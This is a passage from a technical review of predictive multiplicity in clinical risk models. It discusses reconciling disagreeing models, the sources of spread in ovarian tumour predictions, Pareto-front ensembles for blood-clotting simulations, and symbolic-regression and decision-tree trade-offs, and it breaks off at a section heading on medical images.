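Suppose two models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of patients (here $\varepsilon$ is a difference in risk, not the tolerance of a candidate set). Split these patients into those for whom the first model's risk is higher and those for whom the second's is. The larger group contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all patients. Within it, the two models' average risks differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the observed rate must be at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of them. If that model's average is wrong by $\Delta$, shifting its risks by $\Delta$ for everyone in the group reduces its Brier score by the size of the group, as a share of all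 patients, times $\Delta^2$. The reduction is therefore at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Because the Brier score cannot fall below zero, this minimum reduction limits the number of rounds.

Suppose that, among 10,000 new patients, 1,000 have a risk at least 0.04 higher under the first model than under the second. The average risk in this group is 0.12 under the first model and 0.07 under the second. The outcome occurs in 80 of the 1,000, a rate of 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.009. The first model's average is nearly five standard errors too high, while the second's is within ordinary sampling error. The analyst then subtracts 0.04 from the first model's risk for each of the 1,000 patients and compares the models again.

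This correction lowers the first model's Brier score over all 10,000 patients by only 0.00016. Two models' scores can therefore agree to three decimal places even when one model has a large and easily demonstrated error, so the overall score is a poor way to detect such errors.

Roth and colleagues require fresh data, because a model's fit to its own training patients is weak evidence of which model is right. The thrombosis study held out no patients, so it has no suitable data. The recorded outcomes must also be correct. In the censoring example, an analyst who counted the patients who left as healthy would measure a rate of 5.9% in the middle group. The procedure would then reject the survival model that gave the correct 7.8%, and adjust it until it agreed with the wrong model.

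Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned the argument into a practical algorithm. They trained several types of model on four non-medical datasets, on subjects such as income and reoffending, and kept the 25 models with the best Brier scores on validation data. The algorithm repeatedly takes the pairs that disagree most, finds which model in each pair predicts worse on the cases where they disagree, and shifts that model's predictions. It keeps a shift only if the Brier score on those cases improves by a set amount. On test data, the share of cases on which two models differed by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs, fell by between 91% and 99.8%. Accuracy changed little, with relative changes ranging from a fall of 0.7% to a rise of 2.6%.

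This is good evidence that much of the disagreement among near-best models can be removed, but weaker evidence that the disagreement was all error. The algorithm shifts a model partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average prediction of all 25 models, and the shift towards the average produces agreement even if the average is wrong. A separate measure, the distance between predictions and the outcomes of similar cases, improved by only 1% to 5%. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reducing disagreement does not necessarily correct a bias that the models share.

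### Groups too small to test

This argument depends on being able to measure the event rate in a group. In the example with 1,000 patients, the data easily separated average risks of 0.12 and 0.07. With 20 patients, the two models would predict 2.4 and 1.4 events, and almost any plausible count would be compatible with both. The analyst needs about 290 patients in the group to have an 80% chance of rejecting 0.12 at the usual 5% level when the actual rate is 0.07.

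More patients are needed to tell which model is right when the threshold is low. Patient 195's risk was 0.011 under logistic regression and 0.028 under ridge regression, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. If 0.011 were right, it would take nearly 600 new patients with a similar disagreement to reject 0.028 by the same standard. A study of 6,087 people may include that many, but there would not be that many patients who share a rare combination of cancer, age and test results.

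Haghighat and colleagues' algorithm handles this by skipping any pair whose disagreement group is below a minimum size. They also tested a method that corrected each model for each test case using only the five most similar validation cases. Used alone, this method reduced accuracy on all four datasets, and they suspect that five cases were too few.

More data helps, but slowly. For a guarantee that two models will differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on no more than about a share $\alpha$ of patients, Roth and colleagues need a number of patients that grows roughly in proportion to

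$$\frac{1}{\alpha^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the permitted difference takes four times as many patients, and cutting the share of unresolved patients from 10% to 1% takes about a thousand times as many. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, and real models may need far fewer patients. Even so, they suggest that the method suits national databases such as the one behind QRISK much better than a typical clinical study, and that some patients will remain unresolved in both.

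As an alternative to spending more expert time on these patients, Roth and colleagues suggest giving the person the benefit of the doubt by using the more favourable model's prediction. This makes sense for a prisoner applying for parole, who clearly wants the lower risk, but it is of little use for a patient with a swollen leg, because acting on a risk of 0.011 could mean missing a clot and acting on a risk of 0.028 could mean an unnecessary scan.

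## Ovarian tumours and the uncertainty that resampling leaves out

A woman with an ovarian tumour may need surgery at a cancer centre, or only follow-up scans if the tumour is benign. Barreñada and colleagues used the diagnosis of ovarian tumours to measure how much each kind of epistemic uncertainty adds to the disagreement between models. They varied the training sample, the modelling choices, the data preparation and the hospital, first separately and then together.

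Every model used the same six predictors: age, the largest diameter of the tumour, the proportion of it that is solid, the blood level of CA125 (a protein that is often raised in ovarian cancer), whether there are tumours on both sides, and whether small growths on the cyst wall have a blood flow. The main model was a logistic regression, trained on patients from Leuven in Belgium, that allowed curved effects for the four continuous predictors. The variations were:

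- **33 ways to build the model.** These were 27 logistic regressions, three random forests and three XGBoost models. The regressions differed in how they coded continuous predictors, whether they dropped weak predictors and whether they used a penalty.
- **6 ways to prepare the data.** Tumour size came from either diameters or volumes, and there were three ways to fill in a missing CA125 value.
- **3 hospitals.** The training patients came from Leuven, Malmö or Rome.

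Together these make 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. With 100 training samples for each, Barreñada and colleagues had 59,400 models, which they applied to the same 100 test patients from Leuven. They did this with training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. The smallest size is not unreasonable, since Steyerberg, a co-author of the study, gives 359 as the recommended minimum for the main model in the 2026 lecture *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*.

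The table gives the width of the 95% range of a patient's predicted risks, averaged over the 100 test patients.

| What varied | 400 patients | 2,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only, main regression | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Training sample only, random forest | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Ways to build the model | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ways to prepare the data, regression | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
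| Hospital, regression | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Everything | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

With 10,000 training patients, the main regression's average range was only 0.04. The average range over all 59,400 models was still 0.39, and for one patient the range was 0.98. The mean AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in both cases, whatever the sample size.

Decisions followed the same pattern. At a treatment threshold of 0.1, the average share of dissenting models fell from 6% to 1% when only the main regression's training sample varied, but just from 12% to 11% when everything varied. A share of 11% means two models picked at random would disagree about between 11% and 20% of patients. This is less disagreement than a range of 0.39 might suggest, because even a wide range can lie entirely above the threshold.

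### Why more patients do not remove the spread

Suppose that scenario $s$ would give a patient the risk $p_s$ if it had unlimited training data. With $n$ patients, its estimate varies around $p_s$ with a variance of about $v_s/n$. Over all scenarios, the variance of the patient's estimated risks is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{E}[v_s] + \mathrm{Var}(p_s).$$

A bootstrap repeats one scenario on resampled patients, so it estimates only that scenario's $v_s/n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Effective sample size has the same limitation. The second term doesn't contain $n$, because more data brings each scenario's prediction closer to its own limit, and those limits differ between scenarios.

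Each step in the table multiplies the number of patients by five, so the formula predicts that the main regression's range will shrink by a factor of √5. It did, from 0.22 to 0.10 and then 0.04. Judging by the squares of the widths, sampling variation made up about a quarter of the total variance with 400 patients and about 4% with 10,000. This rough calculation assumes that the other versions of each algorithm vary between samples about as much as the main one.

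The random forest is an exception. Its range fell only from 0.26 to 0.17, probably because a forest uses extra data to divide patients into finer groups, each still small. With 10,000 patients, retraining the forest on new samples changed its predictions more than switching hospitals did (0.15). Barreñada and colleagues' conclusion that other sources can outweigh estimation uncertainty is therefore well supported for regression, but not for every algorithm.

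### Three hospitals and their synthetic patients

In the training data, 23% of patients in Malmö had malignant tumours, compared with 37% in Leuven and 51% in Rome. Suppose that malignant tumours look the same at all three hospitals, and that benign ones do too. The odds of malignancy for a given set of findings are then proportional to the hospital's overall odds. A woman whose risk is 0.10 according to a correct model for Malmö would have a risk of 0.18 in Leuven and 0.28 in Rome. Training on ten times as many patients from Rome would make the estimate of 0.28 more precise, but it would not show how the risk differs at the other hospitals.

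These three risks do not contradict one another, because they concern different groups of women. For a woman in Leuven, 0.18 is the right risk, and the other two models apply to women elsewhere. Two thirds of the 59,400 models came from a hospital other than the test patients' own, so much of the spread would be irrelevant to a hospital with a good model of its own. It would matter a great deal to a hospital that has to import a model and has no local outcomes to check it against.

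Analysts can also model differences between hospitals instead of leaving them in the spread. ADNEX, an established model for ovarian tumours, has a separate intercept for each centre (Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues, 2023, *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*). If the local hospital has recorded outcomes, it could also use Roth and colleagues' procedure for correcting models that disagree. Their guarantee holds only if both sides accept the same data, or the same way of sampling it, and choosing Leuven as the place of use would meet that condition. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to implement the procedure, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. On five non-clinical datasets, including records of reoffending, income and credit, it made the predictions of similarly accurate pairs of models almost identical.

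The size of the hospital effect is uncertain for two reasons that work in opposite directions. The first is that three hospitals are too few to estimate a 95% range well. If hospitals' risks for a patient followed a normal distribution, the 95% range over many hospitals would be about 2.4 times the average over three. The reported 0.11 could then be less than half the true value.

The larger training samples, however, were synthetic. Each hospital had only about 1,000 real training patients, so Barreñada and colleagues fitted a statistical generator to each hospital's records, produced 100,000 artificial patients from it, and drew their training samples from these. Any peculiarities of the real patients carry over to the artificial ones, so a sample of 10,000 contains no more information about Rome than the original 1,000 did. Even if the three hospitals had identical populations, chance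 differences between their real patients would have produced an average range of roughly 0.06, going by the main regression's variation between samples. Part of the apparent difference between populations with 10,000 training patients may therefore be estimation uncertainty that the generator preserved.

The generator also changed some relationships. It reproduced the proportion of solid tissue imperfectly, and the two coefficients for CA125 in the main regression changed from 0.64 and 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.86. The main finding still holds, because under the formula a spread between scenarios must persist as samples grow. The average ranges with 400 real patients were also the same as with synthetic ones, at 0.22 for the main regression and 0.46 overall. But the value at which the spread seems to level off, 0.39, depends on the synthetic data.

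### Which scenarios belong in the set

Barreñada and colleagues chose which variations to include and weighted every scenario equally, and both choices affect the result. In the example with risks of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.28, equal weights give a standard deviation of 0.074. Giving Leuven 80% of the weight and the other two hospitals 10% each would reduce it to 0.040. Leaving out the six tree-based models also reduces the average range over ways to build the model, from 0.18 to 0.11 with 10,000 patients.

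Some of the options are hard to defend. One version of the regression splits each continuous predictor at its median, so that a CA125 level of 50 counts the same as one of 5,000. Statisticians have long advised against this, so an analyst who avoids it is not ignoring a reasonable option.

A more serious problem is that one of the three methods for handling missing CA125 values fills them in with the median of patients who have the same diagnosis. Doctors couldn't do this for a new patient, because the diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. CA125 was missing for 26 of the 100 test patients, and if the method also filled in their values, it gave the models information about their diagnoses. The results suggest that this happened. With 10,000 training patients, the random forest's highest AUC was 0.95 when only the sample varied and 0.98 when the preparation of the data varied.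 In the second case, one patient's predicted risks spanned 0.93. Another of the methods, which adds an indicator that the value is missing, could explain some of the gain in AUC, because doctors measure CA125 more often when a tumour looks suspicious.

The 59,400 models are also not a candidate set, because nobody removed the poor ones. With 10,000 patients, the mean AUC was 0.93, but individual values ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and the worst models would have done more harm than treating every patient as if she had cancer. A tolerance would exclude many of these models, but 100 test patients are too few to apply a strict one, because an AUC of 0.92 measured on 49 women with cancer and 51 without has a standard error of about 0.03.

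Whether a poor scenario belongs in the set depends on what the spread is meant to describe. If it is meant to show how much a woman's estimated risk might depend on which research group built the model, the set should include common bad habits, because research groups have them. Steyerberg illustrates this dependence with an experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93. But if the spread is meant to show the uncertainty that remains after competent work, the set should leave out the bad habits. Barreñada and colleagues recommend better education in modelling as a remedy for model uncertainty, which implies that some of it is error, like the neglect of censoring in the cardiovascular models.

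Ledger and colleagues compared a smaller, better-prepared set of models. They trained six types of model on 5,909 women from 24 centres, using nine predictors, and tested them on 3,199 later patients. They allowed nonlinear effects in the regressions and tuned the other algorithms by cross-validation. For 29% of the women, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability that a tumour was benign still differed by at least 0.20.

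Even this overstates the disagreement between good models. The support vector machine was badly calibrated and had the lowest AUC, 0.89 compared with 0.92 for the best four. It was also in the pair that disagreed most often, which put 30% of patients on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for malignancy. The neural network and XGBoost put only 3% on opposite sides. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first pair did not use CA125 and the second did. Still, Ledger and colleagues' results suggest that much of the algorithm's effect on decisions disappears when poorly calibrated models are excluded.

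The list of 594 scenarios is also too short in some respects, since all of them used the same six characteristics and none changed who was eligible for the study. Ledger and colleagues expect that letting each algorithm select its own predictors would have increased the differences between their models. Steyerberg concludes that nobody can quantify the uncertainty completely, because there are too many possible analyses. The range of 0.39 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the uncertainty of a typical patient's risk, because it depends on a list that includes some options it shouldn't and is missing others.

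### Useful for a population, uncertain for a patient

Barreñada and colleagues think a well-developed model can improve decisions across a population even though its estimates for individuals are highly uncertain. They think doctors should still use such models to inform care, but should not base decisions on the estimates alone.

The usual measure of such an improvement is net benefit. At a threshold of 0.1, one unnecessary intervention counts as a ninth of a detected cancer, since the odds at the threshold are 0.1/0.9. Treating all 100 test patients as if they had cancer would find 49 cancers and lead to 51 unnecessary interventions, a net benefit of 49 − 51/9 = 43.3 per 100 patients. A perfect model would score 49. With 10,000 training patients, the median model in the full set closed 18% of the gap between 43.3 and 49, which is equivalent to about one more detected cancer, or nine fewer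 unnecessary interventions, per 100 patients.

One more missed cancer among the 100 test patients would have eliminated that gain, so the study is weak evidence for the claimed population benefit. Ledger and colleagues provide much better evidence. Compared with referring every woman to a cancer centre, each of their six models with CA125 avoided a net 21 to 28 unnecessary referrals per 100 patients. A health service would have benefited from using any of the six, even though they often gave the same woman quite different risk estimates.

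Decision theory supports using a model despite the uncertainty. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One arrives on time on 70% of days and the other on 67%, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because waiting for more data means missing the train. The uncertainty matters only for deciding whether to collect more data for the next journey.

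The same reasoning can be applied to one patient's risk. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a woman who has cancer and $H$ the harm of treating one who does not. If her risk $p$ is uncertain, the expected gain from treatment is

$$\mathrm{E}[p]\,B - (1-\mathrm{E}[p])\,H,$$

which depends only on the mean of $p$. A woman whose risk is somewhere between 0.02 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.12, should get the same treatment as a woman whose risk is known to be 0.12.

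This argument is sound, but it does not justify relying on whichever model a hospital has bought. The formula requires the mean over plausible models, and a single model gives only one of the values in that mean. If the hospital's model gives a woman a risk of 0.05 and the mean over equally credible models is 0.12, decision theory favours treating her, even though the hospital's estimate alone would not support treatment. Averaging the models would solve this problem if there were an agreed way to weight them, but the 594 scenarios don't provide one.

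The comparison with the bus also assumes that the decision cannot wait, but a decision about an ovarian tumour often can. A doctor can order a CA125 test if none has been done, repeat the ultrasound, or ask a more experienced examiner to do it. Vickers and colleagues were writing about whether to adopt a model, not about individual patients, but their point that uncertainty shows the value of more information applies here too. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% may be a reason to get more information before acting.

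Even if a model benefits the population, it may be unfair to a woman whose treatment depended on an arbitrary choice between models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* argues that gains in collective performance have to be balanced against individual rights. This objection has some force, but the alternative to a model is usually a doctor's unaided judgement, and doctors also disagree with one another. A woman can seek a second opinion from another doctor, but if every hospital in the country uses the same model, the second opinion may only repeat the first, including any mistake in it.

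Patients may also want to know about the uncertainty even when it would not change the recommended treatment. Riley and colleagues quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose family was told of a "70% chance of survival". The member now wonders how reliable that figure was and thinks an interval around it might have led to different treatment, but accepts that some families would rather not know. If the model came from a large dataset, an interval from resampling alone would give a family like the member's a false sense of precision.

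Steyerberg suggests that researchers could sacrifice some performance across the population to make individual predictions more certain, for example by concentrating on a few key predictors. This might reduce the variation in predictions between models trained on different samples, but it is less clear that it would make different algorithms agree more. When Ledger and colleagues left out CA125, the share of women whose predicted probability of a benign tumour differed by at least 0.20 between models rose slightly, from 29% to 31%.

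## Blood clotting models and ranges drawn from a Pareto front

Steyerberg's suggestion would give up some accuracy for steadier predictions. When researchers judge models on two goals like this, often no single model is best on both, so there is no lowest loss from which to measure a tolerance. Researchers can instead keep the models on the Pareto front, and some use the spread of predictions from models on or near it as a range of uncertainty.

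### Dominance and rank

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model's rank is the number of models that dominate it, and the models with rank 0 form the Pareto front. The table gives the errors of six invented models on two data sets.

| Model | Error on data set 1 | Error on data set 2 | Dominated by | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.190 | 0.400 | None | 0 |
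| B | 0.220 | 0.252 | None | 0 |
| C | 0.221 | 0.251 | None | 0 |
| D | 0.222 | 0.250 | None | 0 |
| E | 0.223 | 0.253 | B, C and D | 3 |
| F | 0.195 | 0.450 | A | 1 |

Model A is on the front because it has the lowest error on data set 1, although it predicts data set 2 badly.

A model's rank is the number of models that dominate it, which doesn't show how much better those models are. E's errors are at most 0.003 higher than those of B, C and D, but all three dominate it. F is far worse on data set 2, but only A dominates it, because few models have such a low error on data set 1. A rule that keeps every model with a rank below 2 would keep F and discard E. A rule that keeps every model whose error is within 0.04 of the lowest on each data set would keep B, C, D and E, and discard A and F.

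### How the search works

Varner (2026), in *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, describes software that collects parameter values on and near the front. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective as a setting called the temperature falls:

1. Start from one set of parameter values, with the temperature at 1.
2. Change the current values at random, and calculate the new set's error on every objective.
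3. Add the new set to an archive and update the ranks.
4. Accept or reject the new set, with a probability that depends on the ranks and the temperature.
5. After an acceptance, continue from the new set and delete every archived set whose rank has reached a cutoff. If the archive is still too large, keep only the sets with the lowest ranks. After a rejection, delete the new set.
6. Repeat these steps many times while lowering the temperature.
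7. Run several searches from different starting points, merge their archives and rank everything again.

To make a prediction range, Varner runs the model with each retained set and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each set has equal weight, so the range depends partly on where the search stored the most sets. The number stored also depends on the software. On one mathematical test problem, ParetoEnsembles.jl found 6,172 solutions on the front, while a widely used alternative returned 200 after about the same number of evaluations.

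### Simulated clotting and simulated haemophilia

Varner's main example is an established set of equations for blood clotting. It follows 34 substances through 27 reactions and predicts the amount of thrombin, the enzyme that makes blood clot, in the minutes after a protein called tissue factor starts the process. Varner treated ten of the 42 rate constants as unknown and fixed the rest at published values. The three objectives were the errors in the thrombin curve at three concentrations of tissue factor.

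The "true" curves were simulations, not measurements from patients. Varner ran the equations with the published constants, added 15% random noise, and fitted the ten constants to the result. The search produced an ensemble of 222 parameter sets, which Varner used to predict the curves at three other concentrations.

The average predicted peaks were within 6% to 7% of the true ones, even though one rate constant was wrong by a factor of five. Errors in some constants compensated for errors in others. The 95% ranges did less well. Varner repeated the study five times with new noise and checked how often the ranges contained the true values.

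| Feature of the thrombin curve | Coverage of the 95% range |
|---|---|
| Delay before thrombin rises | 100% |
| Time to the peak | 100% |
| Height of the peak | 40% |
| Total thrombin over time | 60% |
| Points along the whole curve | 87% to 90% |

Even five repetitions are enough to show that the ranges for the peak are too narrow. If their true coverage were 95%, two or fewer successes would occur in only about one in a thousand sets of five. The perfect scores for timing are weaker evidence, because ranges with a true coverage of only 50% would succeed every time in about one in 32 sets.

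Varner also simulated haemophilia A, an inherited lack of clotting factor VIII, by lowering factor VIII in the equations. The predicted peak fell from 684 nanomolar (give or take 22) at the normal level to 563 (give or take 22) at 30% of normal and 401 (give or take 21) at 5%. Varner calls the 5% case severe, although doctors usually use that word only for levels below 1%. The true curves were inside the ranges at all three levels, but they came from the same equations with the published constants. The result therefore shows that the ensemble can reproduce its own model under new conditions, not that it can predict how a patient with haemophilia would bleed. Varner reports that the ranges widened as factor VIII fell, but the margin at the peak stayed at about 22 nanomolar and grew only as a share of the prediction, from about 3% to 5%.

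In a harder test, Varner made the model wrong by changing six of the fixed constants by 30% before simulating the data, then fitting the equations with the old values. The predicted peaks were still within 4% to 6% of the true ones, but the 95% ranges contained only 31% to 48% of the points along the true curves. This test is probably a better guide to clinical use, where nobody knows every fixed constant exactly.

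The only measured thrombin curves in the study came from an older laboratory experiment on reconstituted synthetic plasma. Varner fitted the model at 50%, 100% and 150% of the normal level of prothrombin, which the body converts to thrombin, and predicted the curves at 75% and 125%. The predicted peaks were within 1% to 10% of the measured ones, and the predicted ranges contained the measurements. This was a fairly easy test because both predicted levels lie between levels used for fitting.

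Varner states that the ensemble is "not a Bayesian posterior distribution" and makes no claim about which parameter sets are more probable than others. The coverage of the ensemble's ranges depends on how thoroughly the search explores the near-best sets. Varner advises users who need calibrated credible intervals to consider Bayesian methods as well.

### Why a front is not an interval

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and two data sets favour the values 1 and 3. The two errors are

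$$(\theta-1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\theta-3)^2.$$

Between 1 and 3, any change that lowers one error raises the other, so no value dominates another. Below 1 or above 3, moving towards this range lowers both errors. The front is therefore every value from 1 to 3, and it stays that wide with any amount of data as long as 1 and 3 remain the best fits to the two data sets. If 2 fits both data sets best, every other value is worse on both, so the front is the single point 2, however few patients there are.

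The next table compares the front with a 95% confidence interval from pooling the two data sets, assuming that the parameter is an average over patients and that individual values have a standard deviation of 2.

| Values favoured | Patients in each data set | Front | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 1 to 3 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1,000 | 1 to 3 | 1.91 to 2.09 |
| 2 and 2 | 10 | 2 only | 1.1 to 2.9 |
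| 2 and 2 | 1,000 | 2 only | 1.91 to 2.09 |

The width of the front measures how much the objectives conflict, and the width of the interval measures lack of data. Either can mislead on its own. If the best-fitting parameter value is 1 for one group of 1,000 patients and 3 for another group of 1,000, the groups almost certainly differ, but a pooled interval of 1.91 to 2.09 does not show this. If the best-fitting value is 2 for each of two groups of ten, the front has no width, although the parameter could easily be 1.5.

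Even when the data sets differ only by chance, a front has no fixed coverage of 95%. Suppose $m$ independent data sets each give an estimate of $\theta$ that is equally likely to be too high or too low. The front runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, so it misses the true value only if all the estimates are too high or all are too low. Its coverage is

$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = 1 - 2^{1-m}.$$

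This is 50% for two data sets and 75% for three, whether each contains ten patients or ten thousand. The calculation does not apply directly to the clotting model, because that model has ten unknown constants, but it shows that three objectives give no reason to expect 95%.

Varner's explanation for the narrow ranges is similar. The search is good at moving along the front, where the errors change, but may miss changes to the constants that barely affect the errors and still alter the predictions. The data provide the least information about those changes, so a confidence interval would extend furthest in those directions. Allowing sets with ranks up to 5 into the ensemble changed the average error in the predicted peak by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is reassuring about the central prediction, but it does not test whether the ranges are wide enough.

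A front can still help find faults in a model. In the plasma experiment, the ensemble underestimated the peak at 150% prothrombin because the equations respond to prothrombin differently from the real mixture. No set of constants could fit all three prothrombin levels well, and the front showed the resulting trade-off. Repeating the experiment many times would not have removed that trade-off.

### Accuracy against simplicity

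Every objective in the clotting study measured some kind of accuracy. Many clinical Pareto fronts instead trade accuracy against another quality, often simplicity. Symbolic regression, for example, searches for both the form and the constants of a formula that predicts the outcome. If the search also rewards short formulas, it produces a front that ranges from crude one-line rules to long expressions.

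*A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 1,200 patients to identify apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, meaning blood pressure that stays high on three types of drug or requires four. Longer formulas always fitted the training data better, but beyond a certain length they did worse in new patients. The longest formulas were therefore on the Pareto front only because they had overfitted, and including their predictions would make a range too wide.

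La Cava and colleagues chose the formula on the front with the lowest loss in a validation sample and did not use the front to measure uncertainty. The final formula used six features and had an AUC of 0.93 in 300 test patients. It wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease, whom the study's definition excluded. Other formulas on the front contained related features but had a higher loss overall. With more training cases, the procedure might have chosen one of them. For these patients, disagreement among the formulas on the front could have been a useful warning.

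The search was also sensitive to the random seed, so La Cava and colleagues ran it ten times, dropped the models in the lowest quarter for validation performance, and picked the smallest of the rest. The models that were not dropped are closer to a candidate set than the Pareto front is, because each was the best of its run and the worst had been removed.

Models on a Pareto front are sometimes close in accuracy. Rovito and Virgolin (2025), in *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression*, built fronts that trade off concordance (a c-statistic for survival times) against the number of features. The table gives the median concordance on test patients over 50 random splits of each dataset.

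| Dataset | 3 features | 7 features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 0.652 | 0.656 | 0.649 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.756 |
| Breast cancer | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.664 |
| Breast cancer relapse | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.608 |

Among formulas with three or more features, the typical difference is at most 0.02, and in three of the five datasets the largest formulas ranked new patients slightly worse than those with three features. A tolerance of 0.02 would keep almost all of these formulas.

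Formulas with different features place a patient in different reference classes, so the spread of their predictions is not necessarily a measure of ignorance, even when their concordance is similar. Suppose a short formula gives a group of surgical patients a risk of 0.12. A longer one adds kidney function, and gives 0.30 to the quarter of the group with poor kidney function and 0.06 to the rest. Both are well calibrated, since a quarter of 0.30 plus three quarters of 0.06 is 0.12. For a patient with poor kidney function, the front gives a range of 0.12 to 0.30. If data from thousands of patients support the effect of kidney function, 0.30 is the better estimate, and the gap exists because the short formula omits kidney function. If data from only 20 patients support it, the range is just as wide, but much of the gap may reflect estimation uncertainty.

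Kotanchek, Smits and Vladislavleva (2008) avoided part of this problem in *Trustable symbolic regression models*, an early proposal to measure trust by agreement among formulas. They recommended an ensemble of diverse models of similar complexity, rather than the whole range from simple to complex, and demonstrated it on industrial data.

### Accuracy against stability

A front can also show the trade-off between accuracy and stability. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, examined this trade-off in six health care datasets of 569 to 35,954 patients, including ones on blood clots after vein treatment and deaths from spleen injuries. They grew one collection of trees on bootstrap samples from part of the training data, and a second on bootstrap samples from all of it. A tree in the second collection counted as stable if its structure was, on average,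 close to that of the trees in the first. The distance between two trees depended on which variables they split on, at what values, and which class they assigned at the end of each path.

The front of AUC against stability had five trees on average and never more than nine. Once it had only one, so the spread of predictions would have been zero for every patient. Single decision trees are known to change a great deal when the data change, so a front with no width does not indicate certainty here, just as it does not with the two data sets that both favour 2.

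When the front had several trees, the most accurate one had an average AUC of 0.80 and the most stable one 0.763, but the stable tree's average distance from the first collection was 38% smaller. Bertsimas and Digalakis appear to have used the same held-out patients to choose the most accurate tree and to measure its AUC, which would exaggerate the difference in AUC somewhat. Even so, disagreement between the two trees partly reflects the stable one's lower accuracy.

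Their measure of stability also compares the trees' structures, not the risks they predict for patients. Trees with different splits can predict the same risk for a patient. Predictions can also differ between trees with the same splits, if the event rates in their final groups differ. A structurally stable tree may be easier for a doctor to trust after an update, which was the aim of the method, but its predictions for individual patients need a separate check.

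### Repairing the range

The simplest fix is to keep only models whose accuracy is within a tolerance of the best. As one way to choose a single tree, Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest discarding those whose AUC is more than a set percentage below the best, then taking the most stable of the rest. Going by their averages, a 2% limit would exclude the most stable tree, which is 4.6% below the most accurate. To measure uncertainty, the analyst would also have to add back models like E in the first table, which are not on the front but predict almost as well as those that are. For decision trees, the analyst doesn't need to start from a front. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe an algorithm that regularly recovers almost all the near-best trees, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. The analyst still has to choose the tolerance,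 as with logistic regression.

A second repair is to refit the whole front on bootstrap samples. In the example with one parameter, each end of the front would vary with a standard error of about 0.63 for ten patients per data set and 0.063 for 1,000. The distance between the ends would still measure conflict, while their movement from sample to sample would measure lack of data. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and de Franca, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, describes a study of space dynamics that refitted formulas on bootstrap samples, grouped those with similar structures and plotted how much their constants varied. The study presented the results only visually and did not estimate a distribution for the constants.

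The third option, a posterior, replaces the open trade-off between fit and simplicity with a fixed one. One method in the survey weights each formula by how probable it makes the data, averaged over the possible values of its constants. In a common approximation, each extra constant has to raise the total log likelihood by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$$

for the longer formula to gain weight. With the 899 training patients in the hypertension study, this is 3.4 in total, or an improvement of about 0.004 in the average log loss. The analyst also needs a prior over formulas. One group based theirs on how often mathematical operations appear in formulas on Wikipedia, which seems a poor guide to the risk of disease.

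Varner argues that a posterior is hard to define for models like the clotting equations, because it needs a single likelihood and the objectives may not be comparable. This is a fair point about goals such as accuracy and cost, but it is weaker for three thrombin curves in the same units with a known level of noise, because an analyst could simply add their log likelihoods. A better reason to avoid a posterior is that computing one can be slow or unreliable for equations of this kind. Varner suggests approximating a posterior by reweighting the existing ensemble, which would save computing time but could not recover parameter sets that the search never stored.

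Clinical evidence for these repairs comes almost entirely from models without a front. Researchers have applied tolerances to logistic regressions for mammograms and sleep apnea, and bootstrap refits to models of heart attack deaths. Among the studies of fronts, Rovito and Virgolin came closest to the second repair. They rebuilt each front on 50 random splits of patient data, but reported the accuracy of the formulas and not how much a patient's predicted survival changed. Bertsimas and Digalakis used bootstrap samples to grow their trees, then drew a single front from the results. Varner left the reweighting for future work. Reuter and de Franca consider uncertainty in symbolic regression underexplored generally, and the applications they describe come from fields such as space dynamics, rock mechanics and astrophysics.

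## Medical images and covid-19 deaths, where models agree and are wrong

All the methods so far estimate the uncertainty of a patient's prediction from differences between models. They cannot detect an error that all the models share, because it produces no difference. Medical images are a good place to look for shared errors because experts have already labelled them, so researchers can count the images that every model gets wrong.

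### Fifty versions of each network

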